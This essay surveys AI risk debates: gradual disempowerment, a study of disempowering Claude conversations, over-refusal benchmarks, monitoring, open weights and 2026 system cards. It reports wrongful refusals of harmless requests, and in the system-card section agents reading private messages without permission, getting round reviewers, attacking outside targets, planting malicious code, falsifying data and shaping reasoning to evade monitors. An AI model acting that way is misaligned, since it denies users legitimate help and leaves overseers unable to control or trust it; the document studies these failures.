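The flowchart resembles the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden shock or any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but they think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions can't function without human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour.

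If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. AI may also get better at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, even where this hurts people. Competition makes this shift hard to stop. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals.

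Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can spread damage as well as correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a good remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

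In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI systems for land and energy, and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

The theory is a problem for alignment research because every AI system could do what its owner wants while people as a whole lose influence. The hiring agent might rank applicants exactly as each employer asks. Employers might later replace the people it hired with other agents, also for sensible reasons. Each agent would be aligned with its owner, so testing any one of them would reveal nothing wrong.

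The economic figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite show little sign of this. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century. But the paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good figures today wouldn't rule the theory out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

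Their best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. Such governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government no longer depends on its people's taxes, although Norway still relies on their work.

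### Concentrated power

Another argument traces both present and future harms to the power of AI companies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that a handful of corporations control leading AI research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. The corporations' managers decide what to build and how much risk to take, and the people who bear the risk have little say. On this view, a biased hiring agent and an uncontrollable superintelligence would both result from decisions that nobody outside the company could challenge. People who disagree about which danger is greater could therefore still work together to limit the companies' power.

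This is a good argument for a political alliance, but concentrated power doesn't explain every harm. A small start-up or a company with fifty competitors can also sell a biased hiring agent.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish power held by a few people from power that people in general lose to AI systems. The two problems may need opposite remedies. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power among more people, but it would also add competitors, and competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A dominant company could slow down more easily, though perhaps no one could make it. Rules that apply to every company, such as compulsory audits, would limit the companies' power without giving an advantage to the least careful.

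### Evidence from real conversations

These arguments are all mostly theoretical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the first large study of the subject, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

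Sharma and colleagues consider an individual disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

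| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis | About 1 in 300 |

In some cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rate as Claude and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential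 to distort beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also leave fewer ratings about simple mistakes as Claude makes fewer of them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

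Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, much as people prefer sycophantic answers. The exceptions were conversations in which users had already acted against their values and often showed signs of regret.

The individual cases are evidence that a chatbot can harm someone's judgement, but they don't establish that society is losing control. The study counts conversations rather than following people, so it can't distinguish one bad evening from a year of dependence. It also has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that a friend or a horoscope would have encouraged the same suspicions. Even thousands of distorted conversations a day might not affect how courts, banks and elections work.

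The ratings are also fairly rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model rating of "moderate" would meet it whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

The study could also miss gradual disempowerment where it is happening. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, which had almost the lowest rates of risk. Yet a company that uses Claude to replace its programmers would be contributing to what Kulveit and colleagues warn about, even if every conversation were accurate and polite. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link, though they didn't test it: people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, and the work they produce with AI may reflect human values less well.

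### Objections

Jedlička objects that both slow scenarios, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, describe only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they leave out the resistance people would organise as they saw their society decline.

This is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance, but she expects governments to respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Both accounts therefore include resistance but give little evidence for the assumption that it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank, so he doesn't assume that resistance would make everyone safe.

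A related complaint is that nobody could test such a complicated theory. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is an advantage because the world is complicated. That is a reason to think the theory is realistic, but it doesn't make the theory testable. Her diagram of accumulating damage allows for temporary recoveries, so even a decade of improvement wouldn't count against the theory. A testable version would predict, for example, that countries which automate their civil services fastest will become less responsive to voters than similar countries within ten years.

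Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but most governments and markets survived it, so it is also evidence that connected societies can recover.

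The term "existential risk" might seem to lose its meaning if it covers surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social harms have existential implications, and that her scenario uses those that could affect whole systems. Without thresholds, though, anyone can claim that the harm they study is existential. One reasonable criterion would be whether a harm weakens society's ability to notice and repair other harms. Fake evidence in the courts would probably meet this criterion, while a single employer's biased shortlist probably wouldn't. The shortlist is still a serious wrong to the people it excludes, and the employer should still correct it.

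Preventing today's harms may also do nothing about a sudden loss of control. In the invented example, suppose that surviving a hostile superintelligence required a capacity of 150. Even if the erosion stopped completely, the society would have a capacity of only 100 and would still collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that the two kinds of risk need different protection. She recommends monitoring many parts of society for accumulating harm and having separate, central oversight of the most advanced AI.

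### Does work on present harms prevent extreme ones?

Some critics of existential-risk research think that work on present-day harms offers more protection than this. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a version of the distraction argument. It also concludes that people may well prevent an improbable extinction by concentrating on probable harms.

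Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, and that someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before a superintelligence could do without us. They call such steps "checkpoints", at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene. Another would come before any government gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They think the best defence against an AI that tried to manipulate people into helping it would be better public understanding of AI and better tools for detecting manipulation, which we already need against human scammers.

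Richards and colleagues' conclusion is almost true by definition for accumulative risk, because if fraud and surveillance weaken a society, reducing them makes collapse less likely. They therefore recommend much of the same work as Kasirzadeh, although she takes existential risk from AI far more seriously.

The argument is weaker for a sudden loss of control. A checkpoint helps only if people notice it and are able and willing to stop. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without robots or an automated economy, weeks after an OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour. The agents came nowhere near causing extinction, but the incident is evidence that early signs don't always lead to action. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people will be willing to stop: each step towards automation is likely to be profitable, and anyone who pauses may lose to someone who doesn't.

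Whether work on present harms helps prevent a catastrophe also depends heavily on which harm people work on. Tools that detect manipulation might help against a dangerous AI as well as a scammer, though a superintelligence would presumably be much better at evading them. Comparing how often the hiring agent shortlists men and women would not have helped stop the agents in July.

Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, because attention is finite, but that giving priority to known harms does not impair work on existential risk. Finite attention affects both sides equally, though. An engineer who spends a year on fairness can't spend the same year on containing dangerous agents. Their claim would hold if fairness work also contained the agents, which it mostly doesn't, or if extinction were too unlikely to deserve much effort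 of its own.

They do think extinction is that unlikely, and compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs every other consideration, however improbable the loss is. That is a fair objection to someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion, but many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and a risk that large would deserve attention even if the loss were finite.

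## When does a safeguard against one harm help or worsen another?

If there is a real chance of catastrophe, AI companies have good reason to take precautions, but most of the people those precautions affect pose no danger. A filter meant to stop someone making a biological weapon also stops some biology students, and a company that monitors conversations to catch an attacker has to process everyone else's too.

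### Refusals and filters

Training a model to reject dangerous requests more often can also make it reject harmless requests that resemble them. This is called wrongful refusal, or over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a Python program.

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose people ask a model 10 million harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. The filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless questions and catches 95% of the dangerous ones:

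$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 = 50{,}000 \qquad 100 \times 0.95 = 95$$

The filter blocks about 526 harmless questions for every dangerous one. A stricter version might catch 99 of the dangerous questions but flag 5% of the harmless ones. It would then block four more dangerous questions, but also 450,000 more harmless ones.

If each wrongly blocked person loses ten minutes, the first filter wastes about 8,300 hours in total, a small loss if it prevents an epidemic. But stopping 95 questions would prevent fewer than 95 attacks, because some of the people asking would fail in the laboratory anyway, and others could reword the question or try a different model. The delays also fall mainly on people who work in biology, some of whom are developing vaccines, so the filter can lead to deaths too.

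Real filters vary widely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task was the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a more dangerous organism (borderline), then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm). Another 15 requests were openly harmful. The table combines the paper's results with the online *RefusalBench* figures published by Applied Scientific Intelligence, the researchers' employer.

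| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, borderline | Refused, dual-use | Refused, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

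The first six models reliably refused the openly harmful requests, but their refusals of harmless tasks ranged from 3% to 91%. Wrongful refusals more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 without any gain on this test, since the older model already refused everything in the last two columns. A wide safety margin might stop some disguised harmful requests that a narrower one lets through, but the benchmark doesn't measure that because its harmful requests were undisguised.

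The dual-use column is also open to dispute. Weidener and colleagues count refusals there as successes, although those tasks had a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro does badly by that measure because its refusal rate is only 13 percentage points higher for dual-use targets than for harmless ones. The online table instead compares harmless tasks with openly harmful requests, and Gemini's gap of 92 points puts it near the top. So the ranking depends on whether a model is judged right to refuse a scientist who has a good reason to study a dangerous toxin.

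The results also depend on the instructions that come with a request. In a smaller test, changing the general instruction moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by less than 7 percentage points, but those of three models from other companies by 27 to 87. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals gave the same stock reason. Weidener and colleagues think a filter around the models probably produced these refusals, rather than the models assessing each case.

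A model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and fairly old, and found almost no correlation between the rates of wrongful refusals and harmful answers (−0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B had 0.8% wrongful refusals and 0.16% harmful answers, while Airavata, a model made for Indian users, had 41% and 12%. This is good evidence that some developers could reduce both kinds of error. It doesn't show that a developer could loosen an existing filter without increasing harmful answers, because comparing filters of different quality doesn't reveal the effect of adjusting one.

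Refusals meant to protect a group can also silence its members. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Words associated with abuse probably set off the safeguard even when there is no abuse, much as happened with the toxicity removal that failed speakers of African American English. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that some models handled abuse aimed at disabled people much worse than abuse aimed at other groups.

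Context can reduce wrongful refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio, and two of them, Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-V2-Omni, refused 49% and 45% of harmless requests. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate of wrongful refusals for every model. Users can often get past such a refusal by explaining who they are and why they are asking, but this means giving up some privacy.

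Developers can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and then refine the filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In August it reported that the filter was sending about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

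That is a large improvement for people who ask about symptoms or lab results. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own tests and doesn't show what share of harmless questions the filter still blocks. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, without saying how many. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 wrongly refuses harmless requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model, but a model with a low overall rate can still block most questions in a speciality that few of its users work in.

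### Monitoring and identity checks

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a dangerous project split into ordinary-looking questions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. To detect such a project, a company has to keep conversations for a while and connect requests made on different days, perhaps from different accounts.

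Monitoring protects the possible victims of an attack and can also help users, for example by detecting signs that someone may be suicidal. It poses the greatest risk to people with sensitive but legitimate questions, such as a patient hiding an illness from an employer or a dissident hiding from a government. An employer's conversations with the hiring agent also contain the CVs of applicants who may never have agreed to let the developer read them.

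Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag about 3,000 and wrongly flag about 10,000. That error rate is easy to accept if the company only shows a helpline number. If staff read every flagged conversation, about 10,000 people lose some privacy for nothing, and if the company calls the police, some of them could be seriously harmed. A company can therefore reduce the conflict by keeping its response mild until it has better evidence.

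Age and identity checks raise the same problem before a conversation begins. An age check might keep a child away from a chatbot designed for adults, but it may require a passport or a face scan, and it can exclude adults who have neither a suitable document nor a good camera. An identity check attaches a name to whatever the person asks. A company could reduce the loss of privacy by having an outside service confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on their name or date of birth. To judge whether such a check is worthwhile, we would need to know how many children it keeps out, how many adults it wrongly rejects and how often the data leaks.

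Determined users can get around identity checks too. In one case reported by Tom's Guide, requests reached Claude through a platform used by many life scientists. Checking the platform owner's identity would reveal little about who sent each request, and blocking the platform would cut off its other users.

One compromise is to let the customer hold the data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled entirely by the customer. The company plans to offer it to businesses in stages from later this autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use the model without Anthropic keeping their data. This protects their privacy but leaves the company no stored conversations to search if it later suspects an attack. The arrangement is for businesses, so it doesn't help people who use a chatbot at home.

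### Why private and robust training needs more data

Suppose the company wants to train its filter on real conversations. The filter should be robust, so that an attacker can't evade it by changing a few words, and private, so that nobody can tell from the finished filter whether a particular person's conversation was in the training data. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) that training one simple kind of classifier to be both robust and private takes more data than training it to be either alone.

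A halfspace classifier represents each input as a list of $d$ numbers and divides the inputs with a flat boundary. With two numbers, the boundary is a straight line. Ghazi and colleagues call the classifier robust if it still gives the right answer after an attacker moves an input by almost a distance $\gamma$, on a scale where every input lies within a distance of 1 from the centre. For privacy they use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. If $X$ and $X'$ are two sets of data that differ by one example, then for any set $S$ of possible results, training must satisfy:

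$$P(\text{result from } X \text{ is in } S) \leq e^{\epsilon} \, P(\text{result from } X' \text{ is in } S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy. The strict version sets $\delta$ to zero, and the relaxed version allows a tiny positive $\delta$. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of training examples needed grows as follows:

| Requirement | Examples needed | If $d$ = 10,000 and $\gamma$ = 0.1 |
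|---|---|---|
| Robust only | $1/\gamma^2$ | 100 |
| Private only | $1/\gamma^2$ | 100 |
| Robust and private, relaxed version | $\sqrt{d}/\gamma$ | 1,000 |
| Robust and private, strict version | $d$ | 10,000 |

The last column shows relative sizes, not the exact number of examples needed. The relaxed result also assumes that training must produce a flat boundary.

The proof for the strict version starts by constructing a set of possible datasets, each pointing in a different direction. The number of datasets grows exponentially with $d$. Robustness requires a clear gap around the boundary, so no single classifier works for two of these datasets, and the training method has to identify the right one. But privacy limits how much the method can learn from any one example, so it needs more examples as $d$ grows.

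A model can still be both robust and private. Ghazi and colleagues trained such classifiers on images of handwritten digits, with reasonable accuracy. Their proof covers only halfspaces, so it doesn't establish how large the conflict is for a language model. If a similar result holds for language models, a big company could collect more data, while a small hospital might have to choose between robustness and privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the proof to support their call for research on how safeguards interfere with one another.

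### Withholding model weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to send private data to its developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the advantages of published weights, especially in healthcare and finance. But the developer also can't see what people do with the model or recall copies once people have them.

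Withholding a model's weights protects people whom someone might harm with a modified version, but it burdens independent researchers, small companies and anyone who disagrees with the developer about what the model should do. If thousands of employers rely on one closed model, they may all reject the same applicants. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models, which are easier to customise, could make such shared failures less common.

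Users of a closed model can also lose it suddenly. DIGIT reported that US export controls restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 until the government lifted them. A government can restrict new downloads of an open model, but it can't easily remove the copies people already have.

Much of the dispute about open weights turns on marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, the internet and older tools. If two attacks a year would succeed anyway and three would succeed after a release, the marginal risk is one attack a year. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

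1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk from open models.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies were incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses without checking whether the same information is already on the internet. Some experts who seemed to disagree about the danger had studied different steps.

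In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered the risk added by open models low for automated searches for software security flaws, because tools for this already existed and defenders could use them too. They considered the added risk substantial for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone. The clearest documented damage from open weights was therefore a social harm, though arguments for withholding weights often focus on bioweapons.

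Their judgement about software flaws may no longer hold, because it assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved, and two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For biology, the 2026 evidence is mixed, and the trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, so they didn't measure what a new open model would add to the ones people can already download.

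Weidener and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, refused only one of 75 attempts at openly harmful requests. GPT-5.4 Mini and Amazon Nova Pro, whose weights are private, refused only eight and seven. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse, but it does let the company watch for misuse and close accounts. Weidener and colleagues didn't test whether the harmful answers would have been of any use.

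Publishing the weights of a model no better than existing open ones may add little risk, but a much more capable model could be different. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is right, publishing its weights would add a lot of risk. Anthropic earns money from closed models, so an independent assessment would be better.

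One weakness of using marginal risk to guide policy is that each release changes the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although no single step looks alarming. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of, and they leave out AI takeover scenarios.

Developers have options between full release and no release. They could hold back only the most dangerous models, give independent researchers supervised access to the weights, or wait until defences have improved. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the distribution of the images and of models adapted to make them, since the general models are already widely available.

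### Restricting the strongest functions

A company can also offer a model to everyone but limit its most dangerous uses to approved people. But people who need those uses for good reasons often do the same work as people who would misuse them. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that research on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril.

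Even after its August update, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. The restriction may slow an attacker, but it also slows people working on treatments and defences against the same diseases.

Access programmes are meant to solve this. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards. The company is also working with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use its more powerful Mythos models, and says it has enrolled the first participants.

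The rules for joining a programme determine who carries the burden. Anthropic's separate plan for scientists in general is open only to research leaders at universities and non-profits, who can add members of their laboratories. A similar rule for dangerous biology would be easy to check, but it would exclude independent researchers and small companies. Scientists in countries that the US government distrusts might also find it harder to get approval, however good their reasons. To judge a programme, outsiders would need to know how many people apply, whom it rejects and how long applicants wait. Companies could reduce the harm of exclusion by allowing appeals and recognising one another's checks.

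Anthropic restricts cybersecurity help by task as well as by person. Fable 5.1 can help users find flaws in software but not write programs that exploit them. The company reports 60% fewer wrongly blocked requests, partly because it now permits the search for flaws, so some of the improvement comes from a rule change rather than a more accurate filter. The new rule helps defenders who need to find a weakness, but it is less useful to those whose employers won't pay for a repair until someone demonstrates an attack.

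Safeguards can also obstruct safety research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included safeguards, hidden from users, that limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported protests from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with the company. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. Visibility matters for evaluation because researchers need to know whether a poor answer comes from a lack of ability or from a safeguard.

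### Measures that could serve all three kinds of work

Researchers in all three areas need to know what goes wrong in real use. They could learn this from incident reports if developers had to record a biased ranking, a chatbot that encouraged a delusion and an agent that escaped its controls in the same system. Each report would need to cover what the AI did, whom it harmed and which safeguards failed, and the public version would need to omit personal details and instructions that attackers could use. OpenAI has disclosed an account of the Hugging Face attack, but it covers only that incident. A common reporting system for all three kinds of harm remains a proposal.

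A single independent audit could likewise check the hiring agent for discrimination, concealed misbehaviour and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has already audited its own models for both bias and deception, but shared audits by independent organisations are still mainly a proposal. One safety paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote calls for reporting standards that the audited companies don't control, which would make it harder for a company to publish only favourable results.

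Researcher access to models has the best evidence of being useful to more than one field. Betley and colleagues traced a social harm and an alignment failure to the same training examples, which they could do because they were able to train GPT-4o further. Published weights let Al Hasan and Biswas study harmful answers and unequal treatment together. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies' filters can make some research impossible, such as simulations of online behavior that have to include toxic speech. Companies also retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

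More access brings back the problems of privacy and misuse, but researchers can limit them. Weidener and colleagues kept their 15 openly harmful prompts private and published a digital fingerprint of each, so approved researchers who obtain the prompts can check that nobody has altered them. Access to real conversations is harder to arrange because people wrote them in confidence, and most plans for sharing them are still proposals.

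Whistleblower protection has the least evidence of helping against more than one kind of harm, and for now the case for it rests on reasoning. An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company ignored a bias test, hid a model's misbehaviour or skipped a check for dangerous abilities. A law that protected only warnings about catastrophe would not protect an employee who reported the ignored bias test, and one who reported the hidden misbehaviour might not know whether the law applied. A broader law could protect all three kinds of report if employees first took their evidence to a regulator, who could investigate without publishing users' conversations or the details of an attack.

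## How do AI companies combine the three?

People outside an AI company usually know about its tests only from what it publishes, mainly the system card for each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, report on alignment, social harm and catastrophic risk. Some of these results can lead the company to restrict or delay a release, but most of those on social harm do not.

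### Inside two system cards

Anthropic opens its summary with the risks in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and catastrophic harm from misalignment. It then covers cyberattacks, followed by bias, child safety, mental health and elections, which are in the same part as ordinary refusals. OpenAI's summary also starts with a possible cause of catastrophe, Astra's skill at hacking, but the body of its card covers harmful answers, teenagers' safety and health advice before alignment.

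Both companies ran most of the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among its outside evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether the model was aligned or had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work supports only the card's finding about AI research.

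OpenAI had outside organisations test Astra's security and alignment. Gray Swan, which makes tools for attacking AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research looked for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI ran its own tests on self-harm, emotional reliance and teenagers' safety.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of the teenage safety tests, which include eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI chose difficult cases, many of them based on real conversations, and warns that the scores don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. It tested longer conversations about mental health by having Astra talk to simulated users. These are all tests of the model, the innermost of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues describe.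 They can show that Astra answers a distressed teenager better, but not whether teenagers who use it for a year end up better or worse off.

OpenAI gives more detail about alignment. It explains how each test worked, and it describes some of the failures. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running program and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. Some of the main results were:

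| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
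| Did something seriously misaligned in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. But in the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning raised the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model raised this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious failures than Sol.

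Outside testing by AISI found behaviour that OpenAI's decoy test, on a similar subject, had missed completely. AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these, it invented false identities, or made useful contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust before adding malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would attack a real project.

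Apollo Research had three days to test the model Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while another model, Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of samples, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, and this rose to 51% when it reasoned at greatest length. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of bad behaviour as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned.

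OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and this works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. When OpenAI asked the models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%, for reasoning of similar length. A model with that much control over its reasoning could leave out anything that would reveal what it was doing. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert, which pages the security team. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it had done better on the alignment tests. The company says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but doesn't say what the limit is.

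### One model, several verdicts

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model hasn't reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons of these kinds. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, and found the model broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 on bias and users' wellbeing.

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different risks. CB-1 covers what a malicious person could do with the model if no safeguards stopped them, while the misalignment rating covers whether the model would cause a catastrophe without anyone asking it to.

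The difference also shows up in how the model behaves. Opus 5.5 has the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and Anthropic says it is much less likely than recent models to act outside its given boundaries. But when tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. This roughly matches Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's fear that a model would become more useful to honest and dishonest users alike, although one model isn't enough evidence that better alignment caused the drop in refusals.

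Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the "low" rating with a safety case of eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic lists several ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, so the review was hardly independent. The argument is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and one other model, and Anthropic kept the rating when it released Opus 5.5 in September.

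### What can hold up a release

A frontier safety framework makes a model's release depend on some of its test results. If the model has reached a capability threshold, or is so close that the developer can't be sure it hasn't, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it.

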